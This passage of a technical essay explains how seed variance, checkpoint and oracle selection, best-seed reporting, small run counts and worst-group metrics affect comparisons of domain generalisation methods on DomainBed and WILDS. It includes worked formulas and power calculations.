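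In their results table, Wang and colleagues list a variant of their method at 87.0 ± 0.1 on PACS and ERM at 85.5 ± 0.2, the same figure as in the 2021 version of DomainBed. The two error figures therefore come from searches of very different sizes. For their WILDS experiments, they used three seeds and reported standard deviations, so the error bars also change meaning within the paper.

### How much each source contributes

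In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of each source of randomness in training by running 200 trainings that differed only in that source. Their five tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of sentences, judging whether one sentence implies another, and predicting which peptides bind to an immune-system protein.

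Resampling the data produced the most variance. Initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as data order. To measure the effect of tuning, the researchers ran 20 independent searches with each of three common search methods, keeping the other sources of randomness fixed. On average, hyperparameter choice contributed about as much variance as the initial weights. The separate variances do not add up to the total because the sources are not independent.

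Results can still vary when every seed is fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues could not make their object-outlining task perfectly reproducible, and different GPU models gave different results.

In these five tasks, error bars based only on initial weights would miss most of the variance. Initial weights may account for a different share on new domains, because all five tasks drew their test data from the training distribution. The variance from resampling was also close to what the limited number of test examples alone would produce. On Camelyon17, test-set noise cannot explain the spread between seeds, so the seed can matter more there.

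Bouthillier and colleagues also compared ways to estimate a method's average performance. Ideally, each of k results comes from its own hyperparameter search, which requires about k × T trainings if each search takes T. Running one search and reusing the settings it selects for k further trainings requires k + T. With ten results and 20 settings per search, the first approach takes about 200 trainings and the second takes 30.

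The drawback is that the k results now have something in common. If the search happened to find poor settings, all of them will be too low, and averaging more runs will not correct this. Let V be the variance of a single result and ρ the average correlation between two results that share the same choices. The variance of their mean is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V.

The first term is the usual one and shrinks as k grows, while the second approaches ρV. If ρ is 0.2, for example, the variance of the mean is 0.47V with three runs and 0.28V with ten. However many runs are added, it never falls below 0.2V, which is the variance of the mean of five independent results.

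The reported SE also becomes too small, because it is calculated from the differences between runs, which don't reveal how far the runs as a group are from the true average. With ten runs and ρ at 0.2, the calculated SE would typically be about 0.28√V, while the real uncertainty is 0.53√V, almost twice as large.

Varying more sources of variation at once lowers ρ and requires no extra training. When only the initial weights varied, the mean of any number of runs was only about as precise as the mean of two results from the ideal procedure, even in the most favourable task. Varying only the data split raised the equivalent number to between two and ten ideal results, depending on the task, and varying everything except the hyperparameter search raised it to between two and 100. Producing 100 results with this last method took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal procedure.

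Adding randomness makes an estimate more accurate, even though the individual results spread more widely, because the runs share fewer accidental choices and more of their errors cancel out in the mean. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible, including the hyperparameter search where researchers have enough compute. The range from two to 100 shows that the procedure requiring less compute is nearly ideal for some tasks and poor for others.

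### Choosing a checkpoint

Accuracy on a new domain can change considerably during a single run. Arpit and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on TerraIncognita, the DomainBed dataset of animal photographs from four camera locations. In-distribution accuracy was fairly steady during training, but accuracy at the held-out location varied greatly. When several checkpoints have almost the same validation accuracy, small fluctuations determine which one is selected, and test accuracy can depend heavily on that choice.

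To measure how well validation works as a guide, Arpit and colleagues recorded both accuracies at regular intervals within each run and calculated their rank correlation. A value of 1 means the two accuracies rank the checkpoints identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

They then repeated the comparison with weight averaging. In this technique, the software keeps a running average of the network's weights, starting soon after training begins. If θₜ stands for the weights at step t and averaging starts after step t₀, the averaged weights at step T are

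(θₜ₀₊₁ + … + θ_T) / (T − t₀),

apart from a small difference in how the starting point is counted. Ordinary training continues unchanged, but the averaged network makes the predictions in both validation and testing.

| Held-out camera in TerraIncognita | Rank correlation, ordinary weights | Rank correlation, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
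| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Averaging improved the correlation in most of the other cases too, but when photos were the held-out style in PACS, the correlation fell from 0.09 to −0.38. A high correlation may also overstate the benefit. If averaging makes both accuracies rise steadily throughout training, their rankings will match, even if validation cannot distinguish between the best few checkpoints.

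Weight averaging raised ERM's mean accuracy across five DomainBed datasets from 64.0% to 66.5%. Averaging steadies accuracy within a run, but it does not always bring the results of separate runs closer together. The standard error fell from 0.8 to 0.2 on PACS but rose from 0.2 to 0.5 on TerraIncognita. Arpit and colleagues also found that validation accuracy was an unreliable way to choose between runs, with or without averaging, because it correlated poorly with test accuracy across independently trained networks.

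### Combining the seeds into an ensemble

A researcher can average the predictions of several runs instead of their accuracies. The resulting ensemble averages the networks' scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest average. Mistakes that only a few of the networks make tend to cancel out.

The ERM networks trained by Arpit and colleagues had a mean accuracy of 84.4% on PACS, and ensembles of six of them reached 87.6%. This 3.2-point gain is as large as the full range across the nine methods in the first DomainBed study under training-domain validation, and it required no new training method. Ensembles that also used weight averaging reached 88.6%.

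The 84.4% estimates what one network trained this way will achieve, while the 87.6% is for an ensemble that runs six networks on every image. If a paper reports an ensemble for its new method and a single network for the baseline, the reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the method. Using an ensemble of baseline networks would make the comparison fair.

Arpit and colleagues report no error bar for ensembles because all six available networks go into one predictor. The accuracy is still uncertain, since another six runs would produce a different ensemble. To measure this variation, they would have to train several separate ensembles, and five ensembles of six would take 30 networks for each test domain.

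### Reporting the best seed

If a researcher trains several networks, tests them all and reports only the highest accuracy, that figure will on average be too high, even if the method is no better than its rivals. If the results are independent and roughly normally distributed, the size of the bias can be estimated from their standard deviation and the number of runs.

For three runs, how far the highest result lies above the true mean on average can be worked out by hand, assuming the results are independent and normally distributed. The difference between two results has an SD of √2 × SD, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its SD, so two results lie 2/√π, or 1.13, SDs apart on average. The three gaps between pairs of results always add up to twice the distance from the lowest to the highest, so that distance averages 3 × 1.13 / 2, or 1.69 SDs. Because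 the normal distribution is symmetrical, the highest result lies on average half this distance, or 0.85 SDs, above the true mean.

For larger numbers, the expected maximum comes from an integral. All n results fall below a value x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single standard normal value does. The expected maximum, in SDs above the mean, is

cₙ = ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

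where φ is the height of the bell curve. The table applies it to two SDs from earlier examples: about 0.9 points for ERM on PACS and 6.4 on Camelyon17.

| Runs tried | Expected best, in SDs above the mean | Bias at an SD of 0.9 | Bias at an SD of 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.7 | 12.0 |

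On Camelyon17, ERM averages 70.3%, and the best of ten runs would be expected to score about 80%. The higher figure may accurately describe that particular network at the test hospital, because the differences between runs there are real. But selecting that network required labels from the test hospital, and another ERM run would still be expected to score about 70%.

Reporting the best run for every method unfairly favours methods with more variable results. If two methods have the same mean but SDs of one and two points, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 points higher for the more variable method.

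In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The mean accuracy was 90.02% and the SD only 0.23 points, but the results ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. According to Picard, computer vision researchers would widely consider this 1.82-point difference significant.

Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The SDs were about 0.1 points, and the gaps between the best and worst seeds were about 0.4 to 0.5 points. The expected maximum of 50 runs is 2.25 SDs above the mean, which predicts the best result for each network to within about 0.02 points.

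Picard concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan's experiment with a divided test set suggests otherwise for fully trained networks on CIFAR-10.

Researchers can also search over seeds without intending to. Each time they adjust a method and train it again, they get a new random result, and they tend to keep the changes that seem to help. Even if none of the changes has any effect, the final score will be close to the highest score from all the attempts. Picard argues that peer review adds another round of selection, since major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and reviewers favour high scores. Picard did not measure how much this inflates published results. To make the problem visible, Picard recommends varying the seed, and the data split if possible, and reporting the mean, SD, minimum and maximum.

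### Choosing on the test domain

Oracle selection introduces a similar bias even when a paper reports the mean of all its repetitions. In DomainBed, oracle selection picks the best of 20 settings using 20% of the test domain's images, and the reported accuracy comes from the remaining 80%. Luck specific to the selection images therefore doesn't inflate the reported accuracy. But each search trains only one network per setting, so a high score may reflect a good setting or a lucky run. If all 20 settings were equally good, the chosen network's expected score would still be up to 1.87 SDs above the average.

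Repeating the search three times does not remove this bias, because each search picks its own maximum. The error bar may look reassuringly small, since the best of 20 results varies only about half as much as a single result. If a researcher reports only the best of the three searches, the reported score is effectively the maximum of 60 networks, about 2.3 SDs above the average.

Choosing among checkpoints gives researchers still more chances to pick a lucky result. If they measure accuracy every 300 steps in runs of 5,000 steps, 20 runs provide 320 candidates. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the bias is smaller than for 320 independent networks, but large fluctuations in test-domain accuracy increase it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore restrict oracle selection to the final checkpoint of each run. They also point out that the limit of 20 settings can make oracle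 results too low if none of the 20 is close to the best setting.

Oracle selection can change how methods rank. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier works best in every training domain. In the first DomainBed study, it averaged 66.0% with validation on the training domains, one point below ERM. With oracle selection, it averaged 69.2%, compared with 68.9% for ERM. Its lead came from Colored MNIST, where oracle selection raised its accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%. On the other six datasets, ERM was still ahead by 1.8 points on average. The SE of IRM's 70.2% was only 0.2, so lucky seeds probably don't explain most of that gain. Test-domain labels probably helped identify settings that validation on the training domains did not select.

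## What three, five or ten runs can establish

Experimenters don't know a method's true SD, so they estimate it from the same few runs that give the mean. With three runs the estimate is poor, and so is the SE they calculate from it. A confidence interval has to allow for error in the mean and also for the chance that the SE is too small.

If accuracies are normally distributed, Student's t distribution makes this allowance. For three runs, the probability that the mean lies within x estimated SEs of the true mean is

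x / √(2 + x²).

With three runs, a range of one standard error (SE) either side of the sample mean covers the true mean 58% of the time, compared with 68% when runs are plentiful. A range of 1.96 SEs either side covers it 81% of the time, rather than 95%. A 95% interval from three runs must extend 4.30 SEs either side, making it more than twice as wide as "plus or minus two standard errors".

For ERM's 85.7 ± 0.5 on PACS, the interval runs from about 83.5 to 87.9. It is 4.3 points wide, more than the 3.2-point range across all nine methods in the first DomainBed study.

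The uncertainty of the SD has an equally simple form with three runs. The probability that the estimated SD comes out below c times the true SD is

1 − exp(−c²).

This equals 2.5% at c = 0.16 and 97.5% at c = 1.92. Taking the reciprocals of these values of c gives a 95% interval for the true SD, from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. The table gives the same quantities for other numbers of runs.

| Runs | 95% multiplier for the SE | Half-width of the interval, in estimated SDs | True SD, as a multiple of the estimate |
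|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 0.45 to 31.9 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

The fourth and fifth runs are unusually useful because going from three runs to five halves the typical width of the interval. The square root of n accounts for less than half of that reduction, and the rest comes from the smaller multiplier. Halving the width at ten runs would take about 33 runs in total.

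### Small printed errors

Three runs sometimes give similar results by chance. By the formula above, the estimated SD is less than a third of the true SD in about 10% of cases, and less than a tenth in 1%. The first DomainBed study reports 36 results on PACS, from nine methods and four held-out styles. Even if the true SD were the same for all 36, we would expect about four of the reported standard errors to be less than a third of their true values.

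A small standard error from three runs is weak evidence that a method is stable. ERM's average on PACS has an SE of 0.5 and CORAL's has an SE of 0.2, but even if two methods have the same true SD, estimates from three runs each will differ by a factor of 2.5 or more about 28% of the time.

DomainBed's errors are also slightly too small because its reporting script calls NumPy's standard deviation function with its default setting, which divides the sum of squared deviations by n, the number of runs. Dividing by n − 1 would correct for measuring the deviations from the runs' own mean, which is always at least as close to them as the true mean is. *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* reuses the script in its code.

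A test that accompanies the script confirms this. For accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, the expected output is "20.0 +/- 4.7", whereas dividing by n − 1 would give 5.8. With three runs, the printed SE is 18% too small. The shortfall drops to 11% with five runs and 5% with ten.

If this script produced the published PACS results, ERM's SE should be about 0.6, its SD 1.06 instead of 0.87, and its 95% interval 83.1 to 88.3. The script also prints an error with each held-out style's result but not with the average beside them, whose error is in a separate table. This may be why some papers that reprint the PACS results omit the average's error.

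*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a physics paper that trains every model with three seeds, states that it divides by n − 1 and that this makes the SD 1.22 times as large as dividing by n would. It calls a difference between two configurations significant only if the difference exceeds twice their pooled SD. With three runs each, this rule is slightly more lenient than a standard 5% test, because for normally distributed results it would declare a difference between two identical methods about 7% of the time.

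### When runs either succeed or fail

These intervals assume that results are roughly normally distributed, and a few runs aren't enough to check this. The assumption is badly wrong when results tend to cluster around two values.

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image models to judge whether two shapes are the same, then tested them on three kinds of unfamiliar image. In the two configurations that generalised best, most of the five seeds reached high accuracy on all three tests, but one seed in one configuration and two in the other did much worse on all of them. Runs of the same configuration differed only in how the training examples were divided into batches. The paper's main results give the median of the five seeds, which stays high if at least three succeed.

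Suppose each run of a method has an 80% chance of scoring about 85% and a 20% chance of scoring about 60%, with an SD of one point around each level. The true mean is 80% and the overall SD is about 10 points. The chance that three runs all score near 85% is 0.8³, or 51%. The experimenter will then typically report a mean near 85% and an SD near one point, and the 95% interval will almost always miss the true mean. Across all possible outcomes, the nominal 95% interval from three runs covers the true mean only about half the time.

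If every run has succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% after three runs, 45% after five and 26% after ten. These are one-sided 95% upper limits, found by solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate q, where n is the number of runs. If one run in five fails on average, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A mean and SD also describe such results poorly, since no run scores near the mean. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) deals with this by reporting the share of successful runs and the mean accuracy of those runs. It trains small networks to add numbers, tests them on longer numbers than those in training, and counts a run as successful if its accuracy exceeds 20%. For a domain generalisation method, a low failure rate and a high accuracy when training succeeds are different advantages, and an average could hide which one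 a method has.

*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports that some runs collapsed when a small language model was trained to imitate a larger one, with three to six seeds per configuration. One configuration had an SD of 48.7 over three seeds, which is about what two identical results and a third 84 points away would give. The paper describes such figures as preliminary signs of high variance, and says its experiments establish that runs collapse but not how often. That caution is reasonable, because one failure in three runs is compatible with failure rates from about 1% to 91%.

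### Four methods on Camelyon17

The WILDS baselines on Camelyon17 have ten runs each, enough to separate some methods but not others. Koh and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss. Mean accuracy (SD) at the fifth hospital was 70.3 (6.4) for ERM, 68.4 (7.3) for Group DRO, 64.2 (8.1) for IRM and 59.5 (7.7) for CORAL.

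If the runs of two methods are independent, the variances of their means add, so the standard error of the difference is

SE of difference = √(SD_A²/n + SD_B²/n).

For ERM and CORAL, the standard error of the difference is √(6.4²/10 + 7.7²/10), or 3.2 points. The multiplier is 2.10 for ten runs of each method and 2.78 for three. It is smaller than for a single mean because both sets of runs help to estimate the spread, assuming the true SDs are equal. The last column below assumes that three runs would have given the same means and SDs.

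| Comparison | Difference | SE, ten runs each | 95% interval, ten runs each | 95% interval, three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM − Group DRO | 1.9 | 3.1 | −4.5 to 8.3 | −13.7 to 17.5 |
| ERM − IRM | 6.1 | 3.3 | −0.8 to 13.0 | −10.4 to 22.6 |
| ERM − CORAL | 10.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 to 17.5 | −5.2 to 26.8 |

ERM clearly beats CORAL here, though the size of its lead is uncertain. The difference is 3.4 SEs, which gives a p-value of about 0.003 before correcting for multiple comparisons. The runs don't settle whether ERM beats IRM. They provide very little evidence on how ERM compares with Group DRO, because the interval includes both a four-point lead for Group DRO and an eight-point lead for ERM. This doesn't show that the two methods perform equally well.

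With three runs each, the SE of the difference between ERM and CORAL would be 5.8 points, and the same 10.8-point lead would not be significant at the 5% level. If the true lead is 10.8 points, three runs per method would give a significant result only about 30% of the time. With the same SDs, the measured lead would have to exceed 16 points to be significant, so significant results would tend to overestimate the true lead.

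The order of the means is more reliable than that 30% suggests. If ERM really leads CORAL by 10.8 points, CORAL would have the higher mean only about 3% of the time with three runs of each. If Group DRO really trails ERM by its measured 1.9 points, it would have the higher mean 37% of the time with three runs of each and 27% with ten.

These intervals apply to the methods as Koh and colleagues tuned them. For both CORAL and IRM, they selected the lowest penalty weight they tried, so a wider search might have found better settings.

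Three runs can be enough on a dataset where scores vary less between runs. In RxRx1, another WILDS dataset, the model uses microscope images of cells to identify the genetic treatment they received, and the domains are batches of experiments. ERM scored 29.9 (0.4) and CORAL 28.4 (0.3). Even if each figure comes from only three runs, the 95% interval for ERM's 1.5-point lead is 0.7 to 2.3. On iWildCam, CORAL has a larger lead over ERM, 1.8 points, but ERM's SD is 1.3. With three runs each, the interval for that lead is −0.3 to 3.9, which includes zero, so it is less certain than ERM's lead on RxRx1.

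### How many runs a comparison needs

Before an experiment, researchers can calculate how many runs they need. The number depends on the SD, the smallest difference that matters, and the power of the test, which is the probability of detecting a true difference of that size. Researchers often aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level.

For two methods with the same SD, the SE of the difference is SD × √(2/n). With plentiful runs, the test detects a difference when the measured value exceeds 1.96 SEs. The measured value varies around the true one, and a normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 SEs below its mean 80% of the time. The true difference, Δ, therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 SEs:

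Δ = 2.80 × SD × √(2/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 15.7 × (SD/Δ)²

runs for each method. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. The table applies the formula to ERM's SD on five datasets. GlobalWheat, which the earlier comparisons did not include, involves finding the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields.

| Dataset | SD, in points | Runs per method to detect 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
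|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 6.4 | 161 | 644 | 2,573 |
| GlobalWheat | 1.9 | 15 | 57 | 227 |
| iWildCam | 1.3 | 7 | 27 | 107 |
| PACS, average | 0.87 | 5 or fewer | 12 | 48 |
| RxRx1 | 0.4 | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 11 |

The formula treats the SD as known. Allowing for the fact that it is estimated means using a larger t multiplier, which adds about one run per method when n is small. On PACS, correcting the printed standard error for division by n instead of n − 1 raises the SD to 1.06 and the number of runs per method needed to detect a one-point difference from 12 to 18. Detecting a true difference of 0.3 points, CORAL's lead over ERM on PACS, would require about 130 repetitions of the whole DomainBed procedure for each method, even with the smaller SD.

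The smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 3.1 SDs with three runs per method, 2.0 SDs with five and 1.3 SDs with ten. On Camelyon17, these are roughly 20, 13 and 8.5 points.

Researchers rarely know the SD in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends estimating it from a pilot of about ten seeds, then doing a calculation like the one above. Because n depends on the square of the SD, an error in the pilot's estimate can make n far too small or too large. ERM's SD of 6.4 on Camelyon17 comes from ten runs, so the number needed to detect two points could be anywhere from 76 to about 540. Three runs are too few to plan the rest of an experiment. The SD of 0.87 for PACS comes from three repetitions, so the 12 runs in the table could really be anywhere from 3 to 470.

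Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, made the same kind of calculation for reinforcement learning, where results can vary widely between seeds. They covered the t-test and bootstrap intervals, and warned that true error rates can differ from the stated ones when the data don't meet a test's assumptions.

A simulation can replace the formula when results are not normally distributed. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) used one after a five-seed experiment failed to separate its method from four baselines in a noisy environment. Each method's score was its worst case, and lower scores were better. The simulation divided each method's five scores by their geometric mean to isolate the noise, then resampled the results with replacement. It then multiplied the baseline's scores by 1.5 and checked how often a test detected the difference.

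The simulated experiments detected a difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. When the real experiment was extended to fifteen seeds, the method differed from every baseline with p < 0.002. The original null result was therefore weak evidence about whether the methods differed. The power estimates are rough, since the noise in all 4,000 simulated experiments came from only five seeds per method.

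That paper used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the results and does not assume a normal distribution. With three runs per method, this test cannot reach significance at the usual 0.05 level. There are 20 ways to divide six ranks into two groups of three, and only two of them separate the groups completely, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, however large the difference. With five runs per method, the smallest is 2/252, or 0.008.

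*Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) measured how often the winning method changes from one set of five trials to another. It studied a related problem, in which a model must recognise images from classes absent from training. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each method, varying which classes were left out, then repeatedly drew five trials per method and compared the averages. Which of the three leading methods won depended largely on chance. With one dataset and metric, every method, including the simple baseline, had more than a 15% chance of winning.

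### What benchmarks and conferences require

Koh and colleagues ask for three seeds on most WILDS datasets and ten on Camelyon17, because test accuracy varies so much there. The extra seeds are sensible, but they don't make the results equally precise. The SD on Camelyon17 is 16 times the SD on RxRx1, so Camelyon17 would need 768 runs to match the SE of three runs on RxRx1.

The *Submissions* page of MillionTrees, a newer benchmark of tree images that follows the WILDS format, requires at least three seeds. Entrants in the non-standard category may use extra data, but they must still run three seeds and keep the test set out of training and selection.

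NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, sets no minimum number of runs. In its 2026 checklist, authors must state whether their paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. To answer yes, they need error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state which sources of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, what assumptions they made, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

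A paper with three seeds and a clearly labelled SE can meet all of these conditions and still not support its ranking. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, a separate list for authors, includes reporting the exact number of training and evaluation runs. Readers need that number to choose the right multiplier for the SE.

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, quotes the 2021 version of the NeurIPS question, which asked only whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. Recht considers that reasonable, because it is useful to know whether a result is stable or wildly variable, but criticises the conference for adding more statistical rules from 2023 onwards. The Camelyon17 results support the first point, since ERM's SD of 6.4 points is important to know even without a significance test. But a reader who wants to know whether ERM beats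 IRM there needs the SE of the difference, which has to be calculated from the two SDs.

### The cost of more runs

The main objection to these numbers is the compute they require, and NeurIPS accepts this objection. Its 2026 checklist gives "it would be too computationally expensive" as an example of a proper justification for omitting error bars, as NeurIPS (2022) did. The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for reviewers of evaluation and dataset papers add that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

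Researchers can often run more repetitions by testing on fewer datasets, though the results then apply only to those datasets. Eighteen repetitions of the DomainBed procedure on PACS, enough to detect a one-point difference at the corrected SD, require training 1,440 networks per method. Comparing two methods would require 2,880, about 6% of the 45,900 networks trained in the first DomainBed study.

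The documentation for Facebook Research's *DomainBed* (2020) includes an example of a smaller experiment with two methods and two datasets, which cuts the search to five settings and the repetitions to one. That may be useful for checking that the code works, but an SE can't be calculated from a single repetition.

Recent benchmarks still tend to cover many methods and datasets with few seeds. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, mostly on combinations of video, sound and other inputs. For each method and dataset, it tried the default settings and ten random ones, then retrained with the best settings on two more seeds, giving three runs. Three runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 3.1 SDs or more. For motor fault diagnosis, the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%, a gap that three runs could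 detect if the SD of the averages were below about 2.7 points. For sentiment analysis, the best method led by only 1.0 point, so the SD would have to be below about 0.3 points.

Smaller networks also make it possible to run more seeds with the same compute. Picard was able to run 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 by using a nine-layer network and stopping training early, then ran another 500 with longer training to check the results after accuracy had levelled off. DomainBed supports ResNet-18 as well as the larger ResNet-50. A small network is useful for testing whether an idea works at all, but its SD may differ from that of a larger one, as the corrupted-image results for ResNet-50 and BiT showed.

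If earlier researchers publish the result of every run, later ones don't have to train the baseline again. With a very large number of published baseline runs, the baseline's mean adds almost nothing to the SE of the difference, and the new method needs only half as many runs:

n = 7.85 × (SD/Δ)².

Detecting a two-point difference on Camelyon17 would then take about 80 new runs in total, compared with about 320 when a researcher has to train both methods. This works only if the new runs use the same data, network, tuning and software as the old ones. Published averages with an SE would be enough for this calculation, but individual results also show whether some runs failed.

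Releasing the trained models allows still more reuse. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) took the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had already fine-tuned and used their varied accuracy on HANS to test measures of how similar two networks are.

Authors who can do none of this can make weaker claims. The NeurIPS checklist asks them to consider the scope of their claims if they tested a method with only a few runs, and says that reviewers will not penalise honesty about limitations. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, for example, calls a difference a trend if it fails its test but the order is the same across seeds, and gives the ratio of the difference to the pooled SD. It also says that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a smaller one.

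Three repetitions on PACS found no clear difference between CORAL and ERM, with CORAL 0.3 points ahead. The printed SEs of 0.2 and 0.5 give a 95% interval for CORAL's lead of −1.2 to 1.8 points, or slightly wider after correcting the SEs for division by n instead of n − 1. The results are therefore compatible with a lead of more than a point for either method.

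## Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

CORAL's 0.3-point lead over ERM on PACS is in accuracy averaged over four held-out styles. A benchmark can instead score a method by its accuracy on its worst domain or group. Worst-case scores sometimes rank methods differently, and they usually vary more from seed to seed.

DomainBed uses averages, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give each held-out domain equal weight however many images it contains. WILDS also uses averages on some datasets, including Camelyon17, but on four others Koh and colleagues report a figure for the groups that fare worst. The most common such figure is worst-group accuracy. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) gives the standard definition: if Acc_g is the share of correct predictions among the test examples in group g, then

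worst-group accuracy = the minimum of Acc_g over all groups g.

The table compares ERM's results on the whole test set with the headline figures, with SDs in parentheses.

| Dataset | Headline figure | ERM, whole test set | ERM, headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Lowest accuracy over 16 groups | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| FMoW | Lowest accuracy over five world regions | 53.0 (0.55) | 32.3 (1.25) |
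| PovertyMap | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.78 (0.04) | 0.45 (0.06) |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 (0.1) | 53.8 (0.8) |

In CivilComments, the model judges whether comments on online articles are toxic. The 16 groups are the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Splitting by label shows when a model is equally accurate on two identities but flags harmless comments about one and misses toxic comments about the other. All 16 groups appear in the training data, some of them rarely, a setting known as subpopulation shift.

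The other three datasets also include new domains. On FMoW, the model trains on satellite images from before 2013 and predicts land use in images from 2016 onwards, with the same five regions in both periods. On PovertyMap, it predicts wealth in African countries absent from training, and the SDs also reflect which countries were held out. On Amazon, it predicts star ratings for reviews by new reviewers.

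### What each summary can hide

On FMoW, ERM's accuracy is 32.3% in Africa and between 55% and 60% in the other four regions. The average of 53.0% does not show how low accuracy is in Africa. A test on images from the training years would not show it either, because accuracy in Africa is 69.1% on those images.

On PovertyMap, the overall correlation between predicted and actual wealth is 0.78, higher than the correlation within either urban areas (0.59) or rural ones (0.46). Urban areas are generally richer, so a model can get a good overall correlation just by telling the two apart, but this does not raise the lower of the two separate correlations.

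The minimum has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out most of the test data. Of the 133,782 test comments in CivilComments, 520 are toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam. ERM's accuracy on this group is 57.4%, one of its lowest. When this group is the worst, the score depends on 0.4% of the test set, and a method could improve on the other 15 groups without changing its score.

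A low minimum may also have a cause that no training method could fix. Koh and colleagues found an example in New York police records, where the task was to predict which pedestrians stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. At a threshold that found 60% of the weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians flagged by the model had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians. A model trained on the same number of stops, all of Black pedestrians, reached only 13.1% for Black pedestrians. The disparity evidently did not come from a shortage of relevant training data, and Koh and colleagues left the dataset out of WILDS. They could not run this check on CivilComments because its groups are too small.

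When there are many groups, the minimum accuracy can depend on a single outlier. The Amazon test set has 1,334 reviewers, and ERM's accuracy on individual reviewers ranges from 12% to 100%. Koh and colleagues therefore report a percentile instead of the minimum, as researchers who train models across many users' devices often do.

### Why worst-case figures are noisier

ERM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments has an SD of 3.6 points, 36 times that of its average accuracy. Part of the difference arises because each group is smaller than the whole test set. If runs made independent errors on each comment, the SD would be at most 2.2 points (0.5/√520) on a group of 520 comments and 0.14 points on the whole test set. The measured SD is above 2.2 points, which suggests that the runs also differ in their true accuracy on the weakest groups, although an SD from five seeds is itself uncertain.

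A speech recognition experiment separates these two sources of variation. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned one model with six seeds and measured its word error rate for each ethnic group in a dataset absent from training. For Black speakers, for whom the model's error rate was highest, the six error rates spanned 4.68 points. The 95% interval for a single run, which reflects the limited number of recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Six draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.5 standard deviations, and a 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors, so the standard deviation between seeds was about four times the standard error from sampling. On held-out recordings from the training source, the six runs' error rates spanned 0.04 points.

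More test data barely reduced the spread between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged an accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and measured the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. The sampling interval for this ratio became nine times narrower, but its standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes similar findings from earlier work, including a study in which Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times and found that fairness between groups varied significantly with the seed.

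Taking a minimum also biases the result downward. Suppose a model is equally accurate on four groups, and each measured accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with the same SE. The lowest of the four will on average be 1.03 SEs below the true accuracy. Reporting the best seed creates the same kind of bias, but upward. The average of the four groups is unbiased, and its SE is half that of a single group. The minimum has an SD of 0.70 times a single group's SE, or the full SE if one group is always the worst.

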